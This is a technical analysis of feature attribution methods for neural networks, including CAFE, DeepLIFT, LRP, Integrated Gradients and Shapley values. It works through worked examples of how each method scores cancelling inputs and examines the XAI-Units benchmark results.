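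The two versions agree at every input because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Averaging them gives a third network for the minimum, with two hidden units like those of XNOR and net scores of (1, 1). At (3, 2), Rescale gives (0, 2) on both single-unit versions, and RevealCancel gives (1, 1) on both (our calculation). For this function, CAFE is therefore more sensitive to the form of the network than either DeepLIFT rule is.

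Transformers repeat a similar layout many times, because a signal passes both through a block of layers and around it along a residual connection. Dejl and colleagues extended CAFE to the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data, by summing the scores from the two routes. They treat the attention weights as constants, so the scores reflect what the attention layers pass on but not how an input changes those weights.

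### What happens to the biases

Most methods in this comparison give biases no score. CAFE scores them because a network's output may depend more on its biases than on its inputs, as in XNOR, where the output of 1 comes from the bias. The net scores of the inputs and biases sum to the network's output minus the output of a bias-free copy of the network at the reference, so the inputs' net scores alone need not sum to f(x) − f(r).

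The difference matters for a unit with a threshold. ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 at both x = 0.5 and x = 0, so completeness over the inputs would require x to score 0. By our calculation, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a net score of +0.5 and the bias −0.5, because it treats the bias as another opposing input. These scores are useful to someone who wants to know what x would do without the threshold. But the threshold is a fixed part of the model, so x has no effect until it exceeds 1.

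CAFE therefore makes the earlier problem with noise worse. For the unit with a threshold of 1 and twenty contributions, ten of +0.2 and ten of −0.2, RevealCancel gave scores of ±0.05. CAFE with c = 1 gives each positive contribution its full 0.2 and each negative one about −0.13, with the rest going to the bias (our calculation). The positive scores sum to 2, although the positive contributions alone would raise the output only to 1. At c = 0, all the scores would be zero.

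### Two networks for the same function

The main objection to CAFE is that it can produce different scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against LRP and DeepLIFT. They require attribution methods to produce the same scores for such networks, a property they call implementation invariance.

They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition does not refer to how a network is built. They add that a network with more parameters than it needs may compute the same function with two different parameter settings. Which setting training reaches can depend on the random starting values, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on those values.

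*Explaining Explanations* (2020) repeats the concern, warning that without this property, scores may reflect "unimportant aspects of model structure" instead of the model's decisions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, has this property.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to replacing slopes with ratios of whole changes, because the chain rule does not hold for such ratios in general. Along a single chain of units the ratios do multiply correctly, since each intermediate change appears once above and once below a fraction line. The failure needs units that combine several signals (our calculation). They demonstrate it with these two networks, which always have the same output:

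f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g. Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. CAFE gives both networks the same net scores at this point, with 3 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −1 for the bias. Its scores differ at (0.5, 1), where the outer unit is off and x₂ gets −0.25 in f and −0.33 in g (our calculation).

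Those differences are small, but the minimum is an example where they are large. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either the Integrated Gradients scores or the Shapley values. Two methods may reasonably disagree because they make different comparisons. A single method is harder to defend if it credits only i₂ in one network and only i₁ in another when both networks compute the same function on the same inputs.

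### Conflicts in a function that is always zero

An extreme case is a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The output is 0 for every x. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of 1⁺/1⁻. Multiplying both hidden units' output weights by 1,000 would change the score to 1000⁺/1000⁻, and a network with no hidden units that always outputs 0 would have a score of 0⁺/0⁻ (our calculation). The positive and negative scores can therefore be any size for the same function.

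Another axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues is that an input should always score zero if the function does not depend on it. CAFE's net score satisfies this axiom here, since 1 − 1 = 0. A user interested only in the function could therefore read the net score and ignore the other two. Dejl and colleagues say that net scores leave out some implementation details, including whether an input has both positive and negative effects.

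That solution fails on a network that Dejl and colleagues themselves give as an example of overestimation:

y = ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x))

The inner ReLU never outputs less than 0, so the outer ReLU never receives more than 0, and the output is always 0. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 nevertheless gives x a score of +1 and the bias −1. Our calculation shows how this happens:

1. In the inner unit, the bias contributes P = 1 and x contributes N = 1. The unit is off and passes on both.
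2. The weight of −1 swaps them, so that the outer unit has P = 1 from x and N = 1 from the bias.
3. The outer unit is off as well. CAFE estimates the effect of the positive total on its own and passes on 1⁺ for x and 1⁻ for the bias.

The error is in the third step. A positive total of 1 with no negative total would require the inner ReLU to output −1, which is impossible. CAFE applies its rule to each unit separately, without checking whether the earlier layers could produce the inputs the rule assumes. The chest-pain example raised a similar criticism of the Shapley value, which relied on a patient who could not exist. CAFE did not use that patient, but in deeper networks it can rely on other impossible combinations.

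### When the inside of the network matters

Dejl and colleagues accept that CAFE lacks implementation invariance. They argue that invariance is incompatible with their aim of identifying conflicting features even when the conflict leaves the output unchanged.

This reply works for only one of the two networks that always output 0. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) at x = 1, deleting the first hidden unit would change the output to −1, and deleting the second would change it to 1. The score of 1⁺/1⁻ gives the right sizes for these changes, which would be useful to an engineer removing units to make a network smaller. In ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), deleting the input, the bias or the inner unit always leaves the output at 0, so the score of +1 for x is wrong about the network as well as the function.

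The reply is also weaker for conflicts between inputs, because many of them can be found without looking inside the network. Dejl and colleagues define an input-output conflict using only the network's outputs after sets of inputs are reset. The conflicts in the chest-pain unit and XNOR can both be seen from the outputs at the four corners of the rectangle. A method could in principle report these conflicts and still give the same scores to every network that computes the same function.

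The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. CAFE needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) says that methods that pass scores backwards generally use knowledge of a model's internal workings to produce more efficient or more diverse explanations.

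Testing pairs of inputs takes less computation and uses only the model's outputs. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, whose first part detects interactions from the four-corner difference J. It divides J by the two inputs' changes and squares the result. If the model has other inputs, it computes this square once with them at their actual values and once at their reference values, then averages the two. The number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of inputs.

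For XNOR, J = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so the interaction strength is 4. For a network that always outputs 1, it is 0. So the test distinguishes the two without using any hidden unit. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the test finds nothing, which is correct for the function (our calculation).

Archipelago's second part gives each group of interacting inputs a single score, the change in output when the whole group switches from its reference values. In both XNOR and the chest-pain unit, the two inputs form one group with a score of 0. A doctor would learn that the symptoms interact but not which one raised the estimate. CAFE's scores of 0.9 and −0.9 do show which one did. In the linear difference x₁ − x₂, J is 0, so each input forms its own group, with scores of +1 and −1 (our calculation).

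Another option is to standardise the network's structure before applying a method that depends on it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls this canonization. Canonization rewrites a network in a standard form that computes the same function, for example by merging consecutive linear operations into one. The same idea would remove the spurious conflict from ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because the two identical hidden units can merge into one with an output weight of 1 − 1 = 0.

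Merging hidden units cannot decide between the single-unit versions of the minimum, because neither has a second unit to merge. Someone would have to choose one version as the standard, and that choice would determine whether CAFE gives a net score of (0, 2) or (2, 0). The separate scores are more informative here if the reader also knows the network. In the first version, 3⁺/3⁻ correctly shows that i₁ has two active paths of equal size, and deleting the hidden unit would raise the output from 2 to 3. In the second version, the hidden unit is off at (3, 2), so deleting it would not change the output there. The score of 2⁺ for i₁ refers to what the unit would do if i₁ returned to 0.

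## Inputs that almost cancel

Two inputs seldom cancel exactly in practice, so it matters how the methods behave when a sum is merely close to zero. Dejl and colleagues give an example with a unit that adds its two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

In their example, x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ moves from −1.01 to −0.99. The output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the unit switches on in between, so the gradient × input scores jump from (0, 0) to (1, −0.99). The table adds our calculations for the other methods, using a reference of zero and, for CAFE, net scores.

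| Method | x₂ = −1.01, output 0 | x₂ = −0.99, output 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, Rescale, Integrated Gradients | 0, 0 | 1, −0.99 |
| LRP with ε = 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.09, −0.09 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −0.99 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −0.99 |
| Shapley value, RevealCancel | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.505, −0.495 |

The Shapley value hardly changes because it depends on outputs, not slopes. If x₁ switches first, it adds 1 at both points. If it switches second, it adds 0 at one point and 0.01 at the other. The Shapley value is the average of the two cases, so it goes from 0.5 to 0.505. It could jump only if the output jumped at one of the four corners.

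CAFE's scores are also nearly constant at c = 1, but at the recommended default of c = 0.5, the score of x₁ still doubles. By our calculation, the score jumps by 1 − c in general. The ε rule avoids the jump by showing almost no conflict on either side.

The jump reflects a real change in slope. A small change in x₁ has no effect on the output at x₂ = −1.01 and a full effect at x₂ = −0.99. But if the two points were readings from the same patient, a measurement error of 0.02 would determine whether the attributions showed a doctor two irrelevant symptoms or two strong opposing ones.

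### Small denominators in LRP

Near cancellation can also make scores far too large. Suppose that a unit receives contributions of +1 and −0.99, and that the layer above assigns it a relevance of 0.5. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, 0.01, and multiplies the result by the relevance:

1 / 0.01 × 0.5 = 50

−0.99 / 0.01 × 0.5 = −49.5

These messages sum to 0.5, so the rule conserves relevance, but each is about a hundred times as large as the relevance that arrived. Their size depends mainly on how closely the contributions cancel. If the negative contribution were −0.999 instead of −0.99, the messages would be 500 and −499.5 (our calculation). The 2022 review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* calls this explosion of relevance the main issue with the method.

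With ε = 0.1, the denominator becomes 0.11 and the messages shrink to about 4.5 and −4.5. They now sum to only 0.045, so the rule has lost 91% of the relevance. No choice of ε avoids this trade-off, because adding ε multiplies both inflated messages by the same factor, here 0.01/0.11, and therefore shrinks their total by the same fraction (our calculation).

With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule passes relevances of 1 and −0.5 to the two inputs and loses no relevance overall, but, as in the linear difference, these values do not depend on the sizes of the two contributions (our calculation).

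The problem also arises in recent methods for transformers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, which traces the score of a predicted word back through the model's components and divides the credit at each step in proportion to their contributions. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, UNPACK sets a minimum size for the denominator to keep the credit from growing without bound, so the total credit is only approximately conserved. The resulting word scores still passed the same input-removal test as those of dedicated attribution methods.

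### When a score of 50 is correct

A score of 50 for an output of 0.5 can be accurate, depending on why a unit with a pre-activation of 0.01 received a relevance of 0.5. The three networks below all produce roughly the scores calculated above at the input (1, −0.99). The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which outputs values between 0 and 1. The last two columns show how the output changes when one input switches from 0 to its actual value, first with the other input at 0 and then with the other input at its actual value. We calculated all entries.

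| Network | LRP-0 scores | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 50, −49.5 | 50 or 0.5 | 0 or −49.5 |
| sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) | 50.25, −49.75 | 0.23 or 0.23 | −0.23 or −0.23 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.49), bias left out of the denominator | 50, −49.5 | 1 or 0.5 | −0.49 or −0.99 |

In 50 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the relevance is large because the next weight is 50. Alone, x₁ would produce an output of 50, and x₂ reduces that by 49.5. LRP-0 reports both contributions in full, while the ε rule would understate them here by a factor of 11.

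The sigmoid network can never output more than 1, so its scores of about ±50 don't correspond to anything in the model's behaviour. The scores are this large because LRP-0 divides the output, which is about 0.5, by a pre-activation near zero. By our calculation, moving x₂ from −0.99 to −1.01 lowers the output only from 0.5025 to 0.4975 but reverses the signs of both inputs' scores, from (50.25, −49.75) to (−49.75, 50.25).

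Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful results on networks with activation functions that, like the sigmoid, do not output zero at zero. They suspect the cause is the ratio of output to pre-activation, which only the stabiliser limits when the pre-activation is near zero. ReLU and tanh do not have this problem because their ratios never exceed 1. Ancona and colleagues suggest using the function's slope at the origin instead when the pre-activation is close to zero. For the sigmoid this slope is ¼, which gives scores of about 0.25 and −0.25, close to the actual effects of 0.23 and −0.23 (our calculation).

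In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.49), the scores are inflated only because the denominator leaves out the bias. When the denominator includes it, LRP-0 assigns 1 to x₁, −0.99 to x₂ and 0.49 to the bias.

These differences complicate the usual explanation for noisy LRP heatmaps, which is that small denominators amplify the scores of unimportant pixels in both directions. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* gives this explanation and shows poor LRP-0 heatmaps for VGG-16 and for a digit classifier that was trained on images with uneven grey backgrounds and reached 91% accuracy on held-out data. But VGG-16 uses ReLU units, so its LRP-0 scores equal gradient × input if the denominators include the biases. Gradient × input involves no division, so the noise in the VGG-16 heatmap may come from shattered gradients instead.

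### A GELU unit with two large weights

Slope-based methods can also inflate scores without any division. Dejl and colleagues show this with a GELU unit, which computes

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For large positive z, the output is almost equal to z. The dip below zero reaches about −0.17 near z = −0.75. The example has two large weights of opposite sign and no bias:

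y = GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂)

The input is (2, 2) and the reference is (1, 1). The pre-activation falls from −1 to −2, and the output rises from −0.16 to −0.05, a change of 0.11. Dejl and colleagues report the following scores, which we confirmed by calculating them from the weights.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Rescale | −5.66 | 5.77 |
| Gradient × input | −8.52 | 8.69 |
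| RevealCancel | 24.56 | −24.44 |
| LRP | 2.28 | −2.32 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 49.16⁺/0.05⁻ | 0.16⁺/49.16⁻ |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 0⁺/0.05⁻ | 0.16⁺/0⁻ |

Dejl and colleagues use "attribution score explosion" for scores far beyond what the model can output. They apply the term here to gradient × input, Rescale and Integrated Gradients. The input x₂ pushes the pre-activation down, and GELU flattens towards 0 in that direction. x₂ can therefore raise the output from its reference value of −0.16 by at most 0.16, but Integrated Gradients and Rescale give it a score of 5.77.

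The error comes from applying a slope far outside the range where it holds. As the pre-activation z falls from −1 to −2, the output rises by 0.113, so the average slope is −0.113. Rescale multiplies this slope by x₁'s contribution of 50 and x₂'s contribution of −51, although the pre-activation moved by only 1. With weights of 500 and −501, the outputs at (1, 1) and (2, 2) would stay the same, but the scores would grow to about −56.6 and 56.7 (our calculation).

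Integrated Gradients computes the same scores by adding up the output changes over very small steps along the diagonal. Each small increase in x₁ lowers the output slightly, and each small increase in x₂ raises it again. The falls add up to 5.66 and the rises to 5.77, although the output stays between −0.16 and −0.05 (our calculation). The scores correctly describe the slopes along this path and satisfy completeness, but they do not describe what would happen if one input moved from 1 to 2 while the other stayed fixed.

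RevealCancel's scores are about four times as large and have the opposite signs, but they reflect real effects. If x₁ alone moved from 1 to 2, the pre-activation would be 49 and the output would rise by 49.16. RevealCancel averages this rise with the fall of 0.05 that x₁ causes when x₂ is already 2. CAFE with c = 1 reports the rise and the fall separately. With c = 0, its cap on the flows leaves only the small effects.

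LRP avoids the explosion because its ratio of output to pre-activation is Φ(z), which is between 0 and 1. Its scores have the same signs as RevealCancel's, but their size does not measure how strongly the inputs conflict. LRP gives x₁ a score of 7.93 at (1, 1) and 0.20 at (3, 3). Over the same range, the output x₁ would produce alone, with x₂ at 0, grows from 50 to 150 (our calculation).

### Checking a pair of large opposite scores

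A pair of large opposite scores can thus mean two very different things. The inputs may really have large opposing effects, or the method may have multiplied a small change by a large ratio. The scores alone cannot settle which, but a few extra runs of the model usually can:

1. Reset the input to its reference value, leave the others at their actual values, and record how much its presence had changed the output.
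2. Start from the reference, switch only this input to its actual value, and record the change.
3. Compare the score with these two effects. A score far outside the range between them is probably an artefact.

For x₁ in the GELU unit, the two effects are −0.05 and 49.16. The scores of −5.66 and −8.52 fall outside this range, while RevealCancel's 24.56 falls inside it. For x₂, the effects are −49.05 and 0.16, so 5.77 and 8.69 fall outside the range and RevealCancel's −24.44 falls inside it (our calculation).

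Resetting an input is not enough on its own to check its score. In 50 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂), resetting x₁ changes the output by only 0.5, so its score of 50 would look a hundred times too large. Switching on only x₁ gives an output of 50, which shows that x₁ and x₂ do oppose each other.

When the reference is zero, the resetting step is the method Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1. They note that running tests of this kind on every feature can take hours for a single image. Checking only a few suspicious scores takes two runs for each input checked, plus one run at the actual input and one at the reference.

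The check detects inflated scores but does not detect hidden conflicts. In the chest-pain unit, a score of 0 for x₁ passes because it lies within the range from 0 to 0.9. With three or more inputs, the check can also reject a valid score. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), it rejects the Shapley value of −⅙ for x₂ because switching x₂ alone changes nothing in either step (our calculation). When several inputs may be suppressing the same one, the user should reset them together before dismissing the scores.

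The mixed inputs may also be unrealistic. Large weights of opposite sign can arise when two inputs carry almost the same information, such as readings from two thermometers in one room. If x₁ and x₂ in the GELU unit were two such readings, the point (2, 1) would almost never occur, and the rise of 49.16 would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. The slope-based scores would still be wrong about what either input can do alone, but the small effects from CAFE with c = 0 would be more useful than the large ones.

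Comparing two realistic cases avoids this difficulty. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the one name that had not been repeated, and then on matched prompts that lacked this task. In layers 2 to 6, components that earlier experiments had linked to the task appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched prompts. Components in the first layer had also received high credit on the original prompts, but their credit was nearly the same without the task, much as a bias term's would be.

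## A benchmark with features that cancel others

One of the tests in XAI-Units, the collection of handcrafted networks by Lee and colleagues, measures how well attribution methods handle cancellation over many inputs at once. The full collection has seven generators of tabular data, two of images and one of text. The test in question, Conflicting Features, has ten continuous features and ten binary features, each of which switches off one of the continuous ones. We call the binary features cancellers. With xᵢ for a continuous feature, wᵢ for its weight and cᵢ for its canceller, the output is

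y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(1 − cᵢ), where each cᵢ is 0 or 1

A ReLU network can compute this function exactly. Dejl and colleagues, who ran a similar test before XAI-Units, describe a construction that amounts to the following for each pair, where M is a large weight:

wᵢ × [ReLU(ReLU(xᵢ) − Mcᵢ) − ReLU(ReLU(−xᵢ) − Mcᵢ)]

When the canceller is 0, one bracketed term carries the feature's positive values and the other carries its negative values, so the result is wᵢxᵢ. When the canceller is 1, M pushes the inputs to both outer ReLUs far below zero, so the result is 0. Each pair works much like the chest-pain unit.

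Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a handcrafted network with no prediction error and on a trained network with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. They used 1,000 test points and repeated the experiment five times with different random starting values.

### How the benchmark sets the correct scores

Lee and colleagues find the correct scores for a pair by resetting its two inputs to zero one after the other, starting with the canceller. Each input's score is the output before its reset minus the output after.

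Suppose wᵢ = 0.5, xᵢ = 2 and cᵢ = 1. Resetting the canceller raises the output by 1, so the canceller scores −1. Resetting the feature then lowers the output by 1, so the feature scores +1 (our calculation). In general, the correct score for the feature is wᵢxᵢ, and the correct score for the canceller is −wᵢxᵢ if it is on and 0 if it is off. By the same standard, the correct score for chest pain was 0.9.

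The error of a method is the mean squared difference between its scores and the correct ones, over all 20 inputs and all test points. Lee and colleagues report these errors:

| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
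| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling averages over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. KernelSHAP does the same with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

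### What the errors on the handcrafted network mean

On the handcrafted network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients have the same error because they all give both inputs of a cancelled pair a score of zero, as they do in the chest-pain unit.

The reported error of 0.175 is close to what we would expect from a method that misses every conflict. According to XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting*, the software draws features from a normal distribution and weights from between −1 and 1 by default, and switches each canceller on with a probability of 0.5. If the features have a variance of 1, the average of (wᵢxᵢ)² is ⅓. The method's squared error therefore averages ⅓ on both inputs of half the pairs, so its mean squared error should be about 0.167 (our calculation).

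Exact Shapley values would not reach zero error either. For a pair with an active canceller, the Shapley values are ½wᵢxᵢ and −½wᵢxᵢ, half of each correct score, as in the chest-pain unit. These errors are half as large as those of the gradient-based methods, so their squares are a quarter as large. We calculate that exact Shapley values should have an error of about 0.044 when the gradient-based methods have an error of 0.175.

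The reported errors are in a ratio of 3.2 to 1, not 4 to 1. Sampling error is a likely reason. If the software uses the same random orders for many test points, an imbalance in those orders does not average out. We calculate that a feature that switches first in 44% of the sampled orders instead of 50% would produce the reported ratio.

KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so its error of 0.470 cannot come from the definition of the correct scores. Giving all 20 inputs a score of zero at every point would produce a smaller error, about 0.25 (our calculation). The cause is probably too few samples. Captum's *KernelShap* uses 25 by default, which is very few for estimating 20 scores. On XAI-Units' purely linear test, KernelSHAP has no measurable error, because a linear fit can recover a linear function from a small sample. In the cancellation test, the effect of a feature depends on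 its canceller, and this dependence acts as noise in the fit.

The results for LIME fit this explanation. Lasso regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, has about half the error of ordinary linear regression on the handcrafted network. It is slightly worse on the linear test, where there is no such noise to suppress.

A benchmark score thus depends on the software and its settings as well as the method. Lee and colleagues found another example in a test of probabilistic classification, where Captum's DeepLIFT had a mean error of 62.9, partly because a normalisation step was applied at the wrong stage. Computing the scores before the final softmax and normalising them correctly reduced the error to zero.

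### Why training changes the ranking

On the trained networks, Integrated Gradients and Rescale have errors about 0.008 lower than those of Shapley value sampling. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.02 between trials, so it does not establish that they are better. But both methods' errors are only about a third of what they were on the handcrafted network.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads each conflict over several neurons. Some of these neurons may stay active when the canceller is on, so the slopes do not all become zero. They did not test this hypothesis by examining the neurons.

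Another possible reason is that the data contain cancellers only at 0 and 1, while Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between. The handcrafted network switches a feature off as soon as its canceller rises slightly above 0. A trained network may reduce the feature's effect gradually, because the training data do not determine the output when a canceller is at 0.5. The two networks could then agree on every realistic input and still get different scores from Integrated Gradients. This does not violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on all inputs.

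Suppose that the effect falls in a straight line, so that each pair contributes wᵢxᵢ(1 − cᵢ) at fractional values too. With the canceller at 1, the methods would give these scores (our calculation):

- Integrated Gradients gives ½wᵢxᵢ and −½wᵢxᵢ, the same as the Shapley value.
- Gradient × input gives 0 and −wᵢxᵢ. The feature has no slope at that point, but the canceller does.

Missing every conflict would give an error of 0.175. On that scale, these scores would produce errors of 0.044 and 0.088. The reported errors are 0.060 and 0.108, each about 0.02 higher. The error for Shapley value sampling is also about 0.02 above its exact value, so imperfect training and sampling could explain the difference. This fit suggests that the trained networks behave this way, but testing it would require running them at fractional canceller values.

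The trained networks also make it harder to say what the correct scores are. Their mean squared prediction error is 0.160, by our calculation about 10% of the output's variance under the default settings. The benchmark takes its correct scores from the intended function, so a method could describe such a network perfectly and still be marked wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect networks may not match these scores.

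### The earlier experiments

Dejl and colleagues generated data in the same way for their earlier comparison of CAFE with other methods. They used five datasets of 10,000 samples for each configuration. They constructed networks that compute the function exactly, so that the networks' mistakes would not affect the results, and also trained networks with two hidden layers.

The reported error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the measure in the previous table. Gradient × input, LRP, Rescale and Integrated Gradients all have the same error on the constructed networks, and the table lists them together as "gradient-based methods". The headings give the number of continuous features and the probability that each is cancelled.

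| Method | 2 features, 30% | 5 features, 15% | 100 features, 5% | 1,000 features, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based methods | 3.31 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.81 | 1.53 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| LIME | 1.69 | 1.33 | 3.59 | 3.09 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shapley value sampling has about half the error of the gradient-based methods in every column. This matches the expected 4 to 1 ratio of squared errors and supports the interpretation that its scores are half the correct size. CAFE with c = 0.5 has almost the same errors because it also gives half of each correct score (our calculation).

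The errors of the gradient-based methods fall from left to right mainly because cancellation becomes rarer. These methods still miss every conflict in the last column, but only 1% of the features are cancelled there.

KernelSHAP gets worse relative to Shapley value sampling as the number of inputs grows. With four inputs, including the cancellers, its error is close to the exact Shapley error. With 2,000 inputs, its error is about 11 times that of Shapley value sampling. Dejl and colleagues used Captum's default settings, so KernelSHAP had only 25 samples to estimate 2,000 scores. This strongly suggests that its poor result in XAI-Units is an estimation error.

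CAFE with c = 1 also had the lowest error on every trained network. Its errors ranged from 0.35 to 0.52 on ReLU networks and from 0.60 to 1.01 on GELU networks. Shapley value sampling, the best method other than CAFE, had errors between 1.12 and 1.59.

Training did little to help the gradient-based methods on this benchmark. With two continuous features, the error of Integrated Gradients was 3.31 on the constructed network and 3.18 on the trained ReLU network. Training therefore does not always produce the improvement that Lee and colleagues found, even in networks with several neurons. One difference is that Dejl and colleagues' networks had learned the function much more accurately than Lee and colleagues' had, with a squared error of roughly 0.01% of the output's variance (our calculation). Gradient-based methods may miss conflicts in a network that has learned an abrupt switch, just as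 they do in a handcrafted one, but neither study tests whether accuracy, size or something else explains the difference.

### How far the two studies support CAFE

Adam Dejl, Dekai Zhang and Francesca Toni co-wrote both studies, and both define the correct score of a suppressed input as its full effect without the canceller. The two studies therefore do not independently confirm each other.

CAFE with c = 1 computes exactly this quantity on the constructed networks (our calculation). Its error of zero shows that the method achieves its designers' aim without the computation that sampling requires, but not that the aim is the right one. The results on trained networks are more informative because CAFE's rules could have failed there, but they use the same definition.

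Neither study tested RevealCancel, the DeepLIFT rule designed for cancellation. Lee and colleagues used Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which has only the Rescale rule. Dejl and colleagues left RevealCancel out because they knew of only one implementation, for an old version of TensorFlow that did not work with their other software. The R package innsight also implements the rule, but it would not have fitted easily into their Python experiments.

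On the handcrafted network, RevealCancel gives the same scores as the Shapley value, as it does in the chest-pain unit. We therefore calculate that its error in XAI-Units should be about 0.044, a quarter of Rescale's. This is slightly below the 0.055 of Shapley value sampling because RevealCancel needs no random orders. Its error on trained networks is harder to predict because its scores depend on how the network computes the function.

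*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) tested RevealCancel on synthetic data and found that its scores correlated very strongly with the correct effects. But the outcome in that data was the sum of the features' separate effects, so no feature could switch another off, and the results do not show how the rule handles cancellation.

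### Should a canceller get any credit?

Lee and colleagues' benchmark contains a second definition of correct scores that would reverse the ranking. Its Categorical Feature Interaction test also pairs a continuous feature with a binary one. The continuous feature has one weight when the binary input is 0 and another when it is 1. If the second weight is 0, this is the cancellation function. For this test, however, Lee and colleagues reset the continuous feature first and the binary input second.

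In the example with wᵢ = 0.5, xᵢ = 2 and cᵢ = 1, resetting the feature first changes nothing because the canceller has already removed its effect. Resetting the canceller next also changes nothing because the feature is then zero, so both correct scores are now 0 instead of +1 and −1. The table shows our calculation of the expected mean squared error under three definitions, assuming the software's default settings.

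| Scores for a cancelled pair | Canceller reset first | Feature reset first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.042 |
| ½wᵢxᵢ, −½wᵢxᵢ | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| wᵢxᵢ, −wᵢxᵢ | 0 | 0.167 | 0.042 |

Each of the three pairs of scores is perfect under one definition. The reported results show the same effect. In the interaction test, the gradient-based methods have an error of zero on the handcrafted network, while Shapley value sampling has an error of 0.073. Resetting the canceller first is better for finding hidden conflicts, because the suppressed effect appears only in that order. But the benchmark then tests methods for that purpose only, and its ranking does not apply to other purposes.

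The results also depend on the measure of error. Koenen and Wright judge methods by how well their scores for a feature correlate with its correct effects across test points, so scores half the correct size can still correlate perfectly. In the cancellation test, exact Shapley values would have a correlation of 1 for the cancellers and about 0.95 for the continuous features. The gradient-based methods would reach about 0.71 for the continuous features, but their correlation for the cancellers would be undefined because those scores never vary (our calculation).

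In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make a deeper objection to defining correct scores by resetting inputs. They argue that a nonzero score should indicate a statistical association between the input and the quantity that the model predicts. Many attribution methods violate this condition when a model uses one input, called a suppressor variable, only to remove noise from another. For example, suppose the risk of a disease depends on blood pressure, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A model can then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, even though age alone is not associated with the disease.

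Their simplest example, with one sign changed, is the linear difference x₁ − x₂. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus independent noise and x₂ is that noise alone, so subtracting x₂ recovers the signal exactly. At (1, 1) the signal is 0, and the usual methods give x₁ a score of +1 and x₂ a score of −1. By Haufe and colleagues' criterion, x₂ should score 0 because it carries no information about the signal. Completeness would then require x₁ to score 0 as well (our calculation), a result that Dejl and colleagues call a hidden conflict.

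Both sides can point to a change that supports their view. Editing x₂ in the model's input while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but when the noise itself changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. Someone checking how a network computes its output needs to know the effect of the edit, which the scores +1 and −1 describe accurately. The same scores could badly mislead a researcher looking for causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes require different definitions of a correct explanation, but say that developers of attribution methods rarely state which conclusions their scores support.

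Earlier studies tested methods against this criterion. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on a linear benchmark. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines importance as statistical association. This definition only restricts which inputs may have nonzero scores, so it does not determine whether a suppressed feature should get its full effect or half of it.

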